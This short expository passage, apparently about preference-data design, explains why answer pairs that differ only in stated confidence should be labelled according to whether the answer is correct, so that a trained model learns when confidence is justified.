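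Length and confidence are easier to vary separately, since "certainly" and "possibly" take up about the same space. But two answers that differ only in confidence shouldn't be labeled a tie, because the confident version is better when the answer is correct and the hesitant version is better when it is wrong. If half the answers in a dataset were correct, each version would be preferred equally often, and a model that used only confidence would learn no preference between them. Teaching a model when confidence is justified requires pairs whose labels depend on whether the answer is correct.
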